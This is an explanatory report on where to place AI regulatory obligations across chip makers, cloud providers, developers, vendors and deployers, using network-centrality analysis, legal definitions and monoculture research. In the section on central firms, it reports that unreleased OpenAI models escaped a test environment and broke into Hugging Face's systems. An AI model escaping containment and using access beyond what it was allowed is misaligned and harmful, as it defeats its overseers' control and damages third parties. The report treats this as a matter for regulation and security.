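# Where to concentrate regulatory obligations in a network of AI developers, deployers and other actors

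## Who builds, supplies and uses AI, and what regulators must decide

An artificial intelligence (AI) supply chain is the set of organisations and people that make and use an AI product. It includes the makers of computer chips, the companies that train AI models, the software firms that turn models into products, and the businesses, public bodies and individuals that use them. AI laws place obligations on some of these actors, which can be prohibitions or requirements such as testing a model, keeping records or reporting accidents. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). No regulator can watch every chip maker, software firm and employer with equal care, so legislators have to decide which actors should carry the heaviest obligations.

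### From chip maker to end user

Much of today's AI is built on general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots. NVIDIA, AMD and Google design most of the specialised chips needed to train and run these models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Chip companies control who gets computing power and how much, but they know little about how customers use it, since the same chip works equally well for medical research and weapons design.

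Many developers rent computing power from compute providers, mainly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These firms bill by use, so they already measure how many operations a customer runs and how much energy that takes. They can also cut a customer off immediately. Looking more closely at what a customer is running could expose trade secrets, such as training techniques. Data suppliers provide the other main input. Some collect text from the web, some pay people to label examples, and some own platforms where users post material. They shape what a model learns but have no role in how people later use it.

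Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the organisations that train AI models. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer conservatively estimate in *Global AI Governance* that developing a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, costs around $100 million. The developer decides what the model trains on, which requests it should refuse and how to release it. Some developers keep the model on servers they control and let customers' software send it requests through an application programming interface (API), so they can inspect those requests. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These developers cannot see what happens on other people's machines or recall the copies.

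Several other firms may sit between the developer and the final user. A modifier changes the model, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples from one field). An integrator builds a product around a model without necessarily changing it, for instance by connecting it to a company's documents so that it can look up answers. The business software companies Salesforce and SAP have built general-purpose models into their products. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that modifiers and integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs.

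A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital or an employer. It knows the task, the people affected and the consequences of a mistake, but it may not know about weaknesses that the developer found months earlier. Individual users usually know even less about what happens upstream, nearer the source of the chips and models. Reed and colleagues place the recipient, who experiences the result but had no part in producing it, at the far end of the chain. Curl and Rozenshtein add online marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks, because a model that helps someone plan a harm cannot by itself buy chemicals, hire a courier or reach a mass audience.

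Reed and colleagues give several reasons why no one in this network sees all of it. Firms keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and sometimes a firm does not realise it has created a risk. A fault may also arise only when two firms' components are combined, so each firm could test its own part honestly and find nothing wrong.

### Why the chain is a network

A single company can fill several roles in AI, so the word "chain", which suggests that each firm hands its work to the next, oversimplifies the real arrangements. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power, draws data from YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and offers them to the public as Gemini. OpenAI trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, the product built on them. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise legislators to regulate organisations by their role in causing a harm, regardless of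 what kind of company they are. Google would then have several sets of duties, while a start-up with a single product might have one.

The number of steps in the supply chain varies too. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that use another company's model through an API, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a particular customer. Products often combine these arrangements. In one of Brown's examples, a developer sells hospitals a tool that looks for signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The developer buys a voice-recognition model for the tool from another company so that doctors can dictate their comments. Patients' data also go into training the models, so a hospital is a source of data as well as a customer.

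Loops like this are common. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe how downstream firms, those nearer the final use, feed data and outputs back into upstream systems, and how one AI system's output becomes another's training data. Tracing a fault through such a loop is hard because different inputs can lead a model to the same output, and the output may not show which model produced it. An investigator who finds a bad sentence in a training set may therefore be unable to trace it to a single source. Upstream suppliers also need to learn about faults. A hospital that notices its tool missing tumours usually cannot repair the model, and as Brown stresses, it needs a way to tell the supplier who can.

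### A hiring tool and a model that helps attackers

How much any of this matters to a regulator depends on the harm in question. Two invented cases make the difference concrete.

In Case A, a software vendor fine-tunes a general-purpose model for recruitment, runs it on rented cloud servers and sells it to employers, who use it to score job applicants. The tool may reject some applicants unfairly, depending partly on choices that each employer makes. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, that 60 of the men and 54 of the women score at least 50 points, and that 20 of the men and 10 of the women score at least 80. An employer who interviews everyone with at least 50 points interviews women at nine-tenths the rate of men. If the employer raises the cutoff to 80, it interviews women at half the rate of men, even though the model and scores are the same. The vendor will not see the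 difference unless the employer shares its figures, and the developer of the original model is one more step removed from the hiring data. People also disagree about what "unfair" means. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which cannot be satisfied at the same time.

In Case B, a developer releases a general-purpose model that can give real help with serious cyberattacks, for example by finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The user could be a criminal, a government or a student. Attackers have already used AI this way. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a 2025 Anthropic report on what the company called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign.

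Harm in Case A is context-dependent, meaning that nobody can recognise it without knowing who is using the system, for what purpose and on whom. An observer can identify a context-independent harm without knowing much about the circumstances. Harm in Case B is closer to this kind but still depends partly on context, because security teams use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Curl and Rozenshtein regard truly context-independent harms as rare, and give the production of child sexual abuse material as a clear example. They also report a broader objection from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that safety is not a property of a model at all, since whether an output does harm depends on context. The objection is strong for fraudulent emails, because writing them takes the same skill as writing honest marketing copy. It is weaker where a model can help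 attack a hospital network or a power grid, because a handful of malicious users among millions could do grave damage and the developer cannot pick them out in advance.

Curl and Rozenshtein derive a rule of thumb from the distinction, which is that upstream measures suit context-independent harms, while downstream measures suit harms that only someone close to the use can recognise. Upstream measures can restrict a capability without anyone having to judge each use. Curl and Rozenshtein count chips, computing and data as upstream and developers as downstream. That boundary fits Case B poorly, because a chip maker cannot tell which training run will produce a model with dangerous skills, whereas the developer can test the finished model before anyone else has access to it.

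### Kinds of duty, and what it means to concentrate them

A testing requirement obliges a firm to check its system for specified dangers before release. In Case B, security experts would try to get the model to plan and carry out attacks, a practice called red-teaming. In Case A, the vendor would compare the scores of different groups of applicants. Tests can miss new kinds of failure, and developers may learn to tune a model to pass without making it safer.

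Documentation duties require a firm to record what its system is for, what data went into it and where it fails, and to share this with customers or a regulator. They directly address downstream firms' lack of information, but a supplier can only document what it knows and will often want to keep some of that secret.

Incident reporting requires a firm to tell an agency when its system fails badly. US agencies already collect such reports on medical devices, crashes of self-driving cars and near misses in aviation. The hard part with general-purpose AI is deciding what counts as an incident. A crash is obvious, but an employer may never find out that its software turned away the best applicant.

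Monitoring of use continues for as long as the system is running. A firm may have to check its customers' identities or scan requests for signs of an attack. Only a firm that can see the requests can scan them, so the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this when the model runs on someone else's computer.

Liability lets people claim compensation after they are harmed, and the prospect of paying it gives firms a reason to be careful beforehand. But victims must first discover the cause, find a lawyer and prove the case, and a rejected applicant may not know software was involved. Lawmakers can divide liability between firms. According to *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, a briefing by the law firm Lathrop GPM, the state allocates fault in discrimination claims between the developer and the deployer of a decision tool by their relative responsibility.

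Concentrating duties means placing most of them, or the most demanding ones, on one group of actors. Legislators have to choose the group and decide how heavy its duties should be. These can range from light, such as requiring a developer to publish its own safety plan, to heavy, such as making it wait for government approval before each release. The weight can also vary with a firm's size, and in 2026 the European Union added definitions of small, medium-sized and "small mid-cap" companies to its AI Act to clarify how the Act treats them. Legislators must also decide which duties to leave to everyone else. Some of these need no new rule, because older laws already cover an employer who discriminates or a hacker who breaks into a network.

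In Case A, a law could require the vendor to test the tool, document it and report failures, and require employers only to tell applicants that software is scoring them. It could instead require each employer to check the results for its own applicants, and the vendor only to supply documents. Putting most of the duties on the vendor leaves the regulator with far fewer firms to supervise. Putting them on employers means the check happens where the unfairness becomes visible, but many employers have neither the staff nor the data to do it well.

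Reed and colleagues object to putting the full burden on any single party, because that party would be responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. In the regulated sectors they study, such as finance, they would keep the user of the AI primarily responsible and give suppliers duties according to how far they contribute to a risk, know about it, control it and could prevent it. Regulators could still give one group the heavy duties under this approach, provided that others have to supply the information needed to carry them out.

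### The same actor under different legal names

Legal duties apply only to those covered by a law's definitions, which differ from place to place. The EU's 2024 AI Act mainly distinguishes providers from deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system in its work. The Act calls both "operators", along with product manufacturers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, according to a table from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Chip makers and compute providers are not operators unless they also fill one of these roles.

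US state laws tend to distinguish developers from deployers. In the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a developer is anyone who develops an AI system that is available in the state, whether for sale or free, and a deployer is anyone who deploys a system for use there. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is narrower, applying only to technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or health care. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, with a legal challenge from xAI pending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The bill replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that companies must comply from 1 January 2027.

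A "developer" in Colorado can be a company that only sells or licenses such a tool. The term does not cover a firm that has no actual knowledge that its component has ended up in a hiring tool. Nor does it cover an earlier developer whose product an unrelated company has altered for a new use. The developer of the general-purpose model in Case A would therefore probably fall outside the definition, unless it had marketed the model for hiring. Legal scholars use their own terms, which adds to the confusion.

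| Actor in Case A | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 law | Curl and Rozenshtein | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the general-purpose model | Provider (of a model) | Probably none | Model developer | Developer |
| Vendor of the hiring tool | Provider (of a high-risk system) | Developer | Application deployer | Deployer |
| Employer | Deployer | Deployer | End user | User |
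| Job applicant | Not an operator | Consumer | No separate role | Recipient |

"Deployer" is the most confusing term. It means the employer in both statutes but the vendor in both scholarly schemes, so a proposal for "duties on deployers" may refer to either.

A firm's legal role can also change with what it does. According to Hacker and colleagues, a deployer becomes a provider under the EU Act if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, significantly modifies one, or uses general-purpose AI for a high-risk activity such as recruitment. An employer that set up a general-purpose model itself to screen applicants, instead of using a vendor, would therefore take on a provider's duties in the EU, including risk assessment. In Colorado it would remain a deployer, because the law does not treat a company as a developer when it builds a tool purely for internal use. If the model's original developer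 also falls outside the definition, nobody has to give that employer the documentation that Colorado requires developers to supply.

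## Mapping the network and measuring which firms are central

A legal role describes what a firm does for a particular customer. To decide where to place the heaviest duties, a regulator may also want to know how many organisations rely on that firm, directly or through others. One way to find out is network analysis, in which an analyst draws the industry as a graph (a set of points, or nodes, joined by links) and calculates how central each node is.

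### Drawing the industry as a graph

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats each organisation as a node and each AI-related relationship as a link. Supply links point from supplier to customer, and investment links point from investor to the company funded. Partnerships have no natural direction, so they count as running both ways. Each link also has a type and a date, so an analyst can study only the supplies of AI models, for example, or only the investments from the first half of 2026.

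A firm's descendants are all the organisations reachable from it by following the arrows. A fault in the firm's product, or a new rule on the firm, might affect any of them. If the arrows form a loop, every firm in the loop is both upstream and downstream of the others.

### What the measures mean

A small invented network illustrates the measures. A chip factory supplies a chip designer, which supplies a cloud company, which supplies a model developer. The developer supplies three vendors of hiring tools like the one in Case A. The network has seven firms and six links.

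A firm's degree is its number of links. The developer has four, more than anyone else. A regulator can use degree to judge how many relationships a rule on the firm would directly affect. If the law required the developer to document its model, for example, three customers would receive the documents. Degree doesn't measure how much each customer depends on the model.

Betweenness measures how often a firm lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair of other firms, the analyst finds the fraction of the shortest routes between them that pass through the firm, and adds up the fractions. The developer lies on every route from the three firms above it to the three vendors below it, which gives 3 × 3 = 9. The cloud company scores 2 × 4 = 8. Analysts usually divide by the number of possible pairs to get a figure between 0 and 1. Betweenness helps a regulator find firms whose failure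 would interrupt many supply routes, or that a safety warning would have to pass through.

PageRank began as Google's method for ranking web pages. It models a person who moves through the graph by following a random arrow at each step and occasionally jumping to a random firm. A firm's PageRank is the share of time this person spends there. Firms score high when they receive arrows from other high-scoring firms. When the arrows represent supplies and investments, high-scoring firms tend to be those that receive goods and money from other important companies. A regulator worried that one company's collapse would hurt its suppliers and investors could use PageRank to identify such companies.

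Two-step descendants are a firm's customers and its customers' customers. The cloud company has four because it supplies the developer, which supplies the vendors. The count is a rough estimate of how many organisations a fault or a rule would soon affect.

SpringRank estimates how far upstream a firm is. De Bacco, Larremore and Moore (2017), in *A physical model for efficient ranking in networks*, treat each link as a spring that is relaxed when the supplier sits exactly one unit above its customer. A computer then finds the positions that minimise the total energy

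H = ½ Σ A<sub>ij</sub> (s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub> − 1)²

where s<sub>i</sub> is the position of firm i and A<sub>ij</sub> is the number of links from firm i to firm j. At the minimum, each firm's position is an average over its links, in which every customer contributes its own position plus one and every supplier contributes its own position minus one. The method can handle loops. If three firms each supply the next in a circle, the springs cannot all relax, and the three firms end up level. A regulator can use SpringRank to see how early in the chain a rule on a given firm would apply.

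The results for the invented network are below. The PageRank column assumes a random jump 15% of the time. Only differences between SpringRank scores matter, so the vendors' scores are set to zero.

| Firm | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Two-step descendants | SpringRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 2 | 4 |
| Chip designer | 2 | 5 | 0.13 | 2 | 3 |
| Cloud company | 2 | 8 | 0.18 | 4 | 2 |
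| Model developer | 4 | 9 | 0.22 | 3 | 1 |
| Each vendor | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The developer ranks highest on three measures, and the cloud company and the factory on one each. The factory also has the lowest PageRank because nobody in this network supplies it.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration across a whole network by adding up the squares of the firms' shares. Competition authorities normally use shares of sales, but shares of links work too. The index is 1 if a single firm has everything and 1/n if n firms have equal shares, so its reciprocal is the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration. In the invented network the HHI is 0.19, equivalent to about five equal firms. A low value means that supervising a handful of companies would leave out much of the activity.

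### How Cen and colleagues built their map

Cen and colleagues started with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and NVIDIA. For every month from November 2022, their program searched Google for each name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "acquisition". This produced over 13,000 public documents, mainly news articles, press releases and company blogs, dated up to October 2026. A language model processed each document twice to identify pairs of organisations and classify the relationship between them.

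The researchers then merged different names for the same company, so that DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google. They removed individual people, purely competitive relationships and organisations that appeared in fewer than three records. They counted multiple reports of the same kind of tie between the same two organisations in one month as a single link. The filtered graph has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

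To check the extraction, the researchers compared 50 random records with their sources. They confirmed 45 in full, could not check four, and found one that described a completed investment as proposed. This suggests that the ties in the dataset are mostly accurate, but it doesn't show how many are missing.

### Who comes out on top

The table shows the six organisations with the highest degree, counting established supplies, investments, partnerships and similar ties.

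| Organisation | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Two-step descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.0436 | 1,773 |
| NVIDIA | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.0437 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.0339 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.0508 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 0.0409 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 0.0144 | 1,660 |

Google ranks first on degree and betweenness, OpenAI on PageRank, and NVIDIA on two-step descendants. Amazon's degree is little more than half of OpenAI's, but Amazon has more two-step descendants.

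NVIDIA loses its lead when Cen and colleagues count only supplies of goods and services. Google then has 1,019 two-step descendants, Amazon 1,018 and NVIDIA 1,017. The measure separates large firms poorly, because any company that supplies Google reaches all of Google's customers at the next step. The supplies-only count is easier to interpret, because the broader count includes links where a firm builds on another's product without any reported sale or licence. Those arrows run from the firm that relies on the product to the product's owner, the reverse of a supply link, so some of the "descendants" in the table are suppliers.

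SpringRank produces a very different list. Among organisations with enough recorded supply ties, TSMC is furthest upstream with a score of 1.60, followed by the chip company Groq (1.41), the data-centre and cloud companies Crusoe (1.25), GMI Cloud (1.19) and IREN (1.16), and the chip company Broadcom (1.14). The United States, India and US federal agencies are furthest downstream. If only supplies of models count, Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, ranks first, followed by Amazon and NVIDIA.

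Surprisingly, NVIDIA is not among the top six for supplies in general, even though data-centre companies such as IREN buy its chips. This is probably because NVIDIA is also a customer. For example, the dataset includes IBM supplying it with language models, and ties like that lower its average position. A company with many roles ends up in the middle even if it is far upstream in one of them. Missing records have the opposite effect, because a cloud company whose suppliers never appear in the news will seem further upstream than it is.

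The kind of tie counted affects the ranking as much as the choice of measure does. Cen and colleagues also divided the network into communities of organisations that deal mostly with one another, and counted each organisation's neighbours outside its own community. For computing and hardware, NVIDIA has the most such neighbours (165), followed by AMD (48). For AI models, OpenAI has the most (213), followed by Google (177) and Anthropic (168). The Open Secure AI Alliance has the most ties related to AI security, with 202, twice as many as Anthropic. It probably leads because an alliance has a tie to every member, which does not make it the best place for a security duty.

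A legislator who wanted to regulate "the most central company" could choose Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA or TSMC and cite a measure of centrality to support any of these choices. A duty to test models would suit OpenAI or Google but make little sense for TSMC, which manufactures chips to its customers' designs.

### How concentrated the network is

Cen and colleagues measured concentration using established ties between companies. Each company's share is its share of those ties.

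| Ties counted | Companies | Share held by top 10% | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |

Computing and hardware are the most concentrated, and models come second. This gives some support to putting duties upstream, where a regulator would have fewer firms to watch. But the 80% figure is for the top tenth of 3,677 companies, which is about 368, and few agencies could supervise that many closely.

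The index is low partly because it counts ties and ignores their size. TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*, which alone would give the market for making them an HHI of at least 0.81. Yet TSMC has 27 neighbours outside its community, which ranks it only eighth in computing and hardware. That ranking doesn't reflect how heavily AI chip designers rely on TSMC to make their chips. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that revenue shares would probably show higher concentration.

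They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The share of ties held by the top 10% has grown since late 2023, and so has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. But the reciprocal of the HHI has also risen, so the HHI itself has fallen, which indicates that ties are more widely spread. Both trends can occur when many small companies join a network, because they add barely connected firms, which increases inequality, while also reducing each leading firm's share of the total. A regulator could then find that the same few companies still have the most ties while a growing number of others are beyond its reach.

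### Investments that come back as sales

Some of the strongest ties in the network are between companies and the customers they finance. The technology site Built In defines circular financing as an arrangement in which a supplier is also a major investor, so the money it invests returns through purchases or long-term contracts.

The direction of the arrows determines whether an analyst will notice such a circle. In Cen and colleagues' graph, NVIDIA's investment in OpenAI and its supply of chips both point from NVIDIA to OpenAI, so the two links don't form a circle. In Francis's online map of AI deals, *Is there an AI bubble?*, every arrow points in the direction the money moves, so OpenAI's payments for chips point back to NVIDIA and complete the circle.

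Longer circles are harder to spot. Cen and colleagues collected records showing that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi company G42. G42 was a founding partner of MGX, an investment firm that later invested in OpenAI. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. These records show that the four companies are financially connected, but not that the same money went all the way round.

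The graph counts an investment tie once per month whether it is worth $1 billion or $100 billion, so it also misses changes in the size of a deal, which can be large. NVIDIA signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure, but by February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling that figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). In July 2026 the companies were discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion for OpenAI's data-centre leases, along with $350 billion of financing for chips, as the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *英伟达7500亿美元AI交易引争议，“循环融资”风险再受关注* (2026). NVIDIA signed a guarantee for $105 billion in August, according to Francis.

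Huang rejects the label "circular". 财联社 quotes Huang as saying that NVIDIA had supplied only a small part of the money the cloud company CoreWeave would eventually need. This is a fair reply to the charge that NVIDIA is simply paying for its own sales, but it is less convincing for guarantees, since NVIDIA would have to pay if OpenAI could not.

In a January letter to the Treasury Secretary, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), four US senators warned that AI companies unable to service their debts could cause losses across connected financial institutions. The AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* cites the senators' request for an investigation as a strong example. It calls for federal policymakers to distinguish clearly between sound investments and fraudulent "round-tripping", meaning sham trades that inflate a company's reported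 results. By November 2026, NVIDIA's deals faced the prospect of closer US oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia's AI Financing Deals May Face Tighter US Scrutiny Over Financial Stability*.

These are mainly questions for financial regulators, but they also affect who can be trusted with a safety duty. Google supplies Anthropic, invests in it and, as 财联社 reports, has guaranteed its lease payments at five data-centre sites. A law might require compute providers to cut off any developer that broke safety rules. If Google cut off Anthropic under such a law, it would lose a customer, damage its own investment and perhaps have to pay Anthropic's rent. Google might still comply, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on Google's report alone.

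### What the map leaves out

The starting list strongly influences the rankings. The 15 organisations with the highest degree in the study were all among the 36 that Cen and colleagues searched for by name. The searches also found thousands of other organisations, but only in documents returned for one of the 36. The ranking therefore can't show whether TSMC or AMD would score as highly after an equally thorough search. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, for example, is safer because both were on the list.

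The sources are skewed too. The researchers searched in English, with their location set to San Francisco, and could not collect pages behind paywalls. Yahoo Finance supplied about 21% of the extracted relationships and TechCrunch another 17%. Press releases may exaggerate a partnership, and a confidential contract or a free download may leave no public trace.

Press attention also affects the link count. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in 48 months, with investment ties in all 48, partnerships in 47 and supply ties in 39. Each type of tie counts once a month, so this pair accounts for at least 134 of the 37,472 links, while a hospital that renews a software contract every year with little press coverage might account for one.

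### Why the most central firm may be the wrong target

To identify chokepoints, a regulator with a complete map of the network would still need to know how quickly each customer could switch suppliers. A chokepoint is an actor or small group through which many others must obtain something they need, and a firm can have a high degree without being one. For example, a company that rents computing power from three cloud providers has three ties but could manage without any one of them, while a company that rents from a single provider has one tie and may have no alternative.

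Centrality is also a poor guide to who can prevent a harm. In Case A, an employer might have a single link, to the vendor of its hiring tool, and so rank near the bottom on every measure except perhaps PageRank. Yet the employer chooses the cutoff score and holds the figures that would reveal unequal treatment, while Google could be the most central company in the industry and know nothing about the applicants. In Case B, a law that applied only to well-connected firms would not cover a small developer with no business partners, even though that developer could release an open-weight model that helps attackers as much as one from OpenAI.

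Central firms can still be good places for some duties, because a rule there reaches many organisations at once and a failure there can spread widely. Cen and colleagues record an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face has 1,453 two-step descendants in the dataset, and a map of its customers would help a regulator decide whom to warn after a break-in. But preventing this break-in depended on how securely OpenAI had sealed off its test environment, and a developer with no customers would have needed the same precautions.

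## Finding dependencies that are not visible

A map drawn from public documents leaves out suppliers that firms rely on without knowing it. An employer knows who sold it a hiring tool, but may not know which model the tool runs on or whose servers run the model. A hidden dependency is reliance on a supplier that the relying firm or the regulator does not know about.

### How far a firm can see

Firms usually know the companies they deal with directly, and perhaps some of those companies' own suppliers. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see, upstream or downstream. They conclude that assessing a model's risks reliably requires knowing enough about both how a developer built it and how people use it, and that often nobody does.

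A list of suppliers can also be out of date as soon as someone writes it, because the firms involved may change from one use to the next. In one example, software that detects a face in a video sends the image to a separate recognition service, which has its own suppliers. If the video contains no faces, neither the service nor its suppliers are involved.

The same company may also appear several times in one chain. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of an app whose developer buys an AI service. A single cloud provider runs the servers behind that service, supplies another cloud company further along the chain, and hosts the finished app. The developer might think it has spread its risk across several suppliers, when a failure at that provider could bring down all of them.

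Even a model's instructions can be hidden. Firms steer language models with system prompts, standing instructions placed before each user's request. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add a prompt but sees only its own. In Case A, the vendor could tell the model to favour recent experience and the employer could tell it to favour long experience, and neither would know why the scores looked odd.

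A company's customers may not know which other companies it relies on. In November 2025, OpenAI told its business customers that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, whose software OpenAI used to analyse visits to its developer website, and had copied the names and email addresses of some API users. Those users had an agreement with OpenAI, but many had probably never heard of Mixpanel before then.

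A regulator who asks employers to name their suppliers will learn only about the suppliers those employers know of, so the industry will look more varied than it is.

### Four vendors and two models

Suppose twelve employers buy hiring tools from four vendors, three employers to each. The concentration index (HHI) for vendors is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The regulator then learns that three of the vendors built their tools on the same general-purpose model and the fourth used another. One model serves nine employers and the other serves three, so the HHI for models is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. If the developers of both models rent from the same cloud company, the HHI for cloud services is 1.

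| Suppliers counted | Shares of employers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Employers relying on the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | 25% each | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Models | 75% and 25% | 0.625 | 1.6 | 9 |
| Cloud companies | 100% | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Whether the cloud company should have the heaviest duties depends on the danger. If its servers fail, all twelve employers lose their tools. But if the more popular model underrates applicants with career breaks, nine employers may reject the same people, and the cloud company has no influence over that.

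Tools can also share mistakes without sharing outages. If the three vendors each downloaded the same open-weight model and ran it on their own servers, no single breakdown would stop all three tools, but they could still share the model's mistakes. A regulator therefore needs to count cloud companies and similar services when looking for shared outages, and models and training data when looking for shared mistakes.

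### One failure that stops many services

Sharing a supplier does not make an outage more likely for any one employer. Suppose each model is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 0.12 of the twelve employers are without a tool at any moment, whether or not the vendors share a model. But the chance that at least nine employers lose their tools together is about four in a million if all four vendors use separate models, and 1% if three of them share one. An employer that tracks only its own downtime would see no difference, so it has little reason to pay its vendor to use a less popular model.

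An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 showed that competing AI services can depend on the same supplier. Many websites use Cloudflare to speed up traffic and block attacks, and its failure left people unable to reach ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the social network X. Cloudflare traced the problem to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. The file then exceeded a size limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors that train their own models, so a regulator would naturally treat each as a substitute for the other. But a firm whose staff used Claude's website as a backup for ChatGPT's could have lost both at once.

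### Many services making the same mistake

Shared mistakes are harder to notice because every service appears to be working. Suppose each of the four hiring tools wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and a good applicant applies to one employer from each vendor. If the tools err independently, the chance of four wrong rejections is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If the three tools built on the same model always make the same errors and the fourth errs independently, the chance rises to 0.1², or one in 100, even though each tool is as accurate as before.

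Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop so uniform that one disease can destroy it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that this reliance can do damage even without an unusual shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, even though the two would hire better people overall if both used their own staff.

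A small example shows how this can happen. Three applicants apply, and only the best is worth anything to the firms. Each ranking is a noisy version of the true order. A ranking's probability is multiplied by 0.5 for each pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order if staff produced it, or by 0.46 if the algorithm did. This is the Mallows model, one of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan consider. The algorithm puts the best applicant first 59.8% of the time, and staff do so 57.1% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant.

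| | Competitor uses its own staff | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

The firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its competitor does. But when both firms use it, the chance that either hires the best applicant is 87.3%, compared with 88.4% when both use their own staff. An independent second opinion sometimes identifies a good applicant whom the first firm overlooked, and firms that share a ranking lose that second opinion.

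The loss in this example is only about one percentage point, and a much more accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the lost value in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture. Both results are about total value, which can be high even when every firm rejects the same applicants.

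*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures that risk to individuals by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the four-vendor example, the result would be 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100.

They first tested whether shared training data raises this ratio. Using German credit records and US census data, they trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. The models were trained either on records of the same people or on records of different people from the same dataset. Sharing records generally led the models to fail the same people more often, even though overall error rates barely changed. The overlap was also larger for individuals than for racial groups. An auditor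 who checked each model's accuracy and compared average results across groups could therefore miss this overlap.

Sharing a model gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. To their surprise, errors overlapped more among systems trained from scratch on the photographs than among systems built on CLIP. Among the CLIP systems, errors overlapped more when the model was left unchanged and given a simple classifier than when it was fine-tuned. So the number of employers that rely on a model is the most that could repeat its mistake. How many actually repeat it depends partly on how vendors adapted the model.

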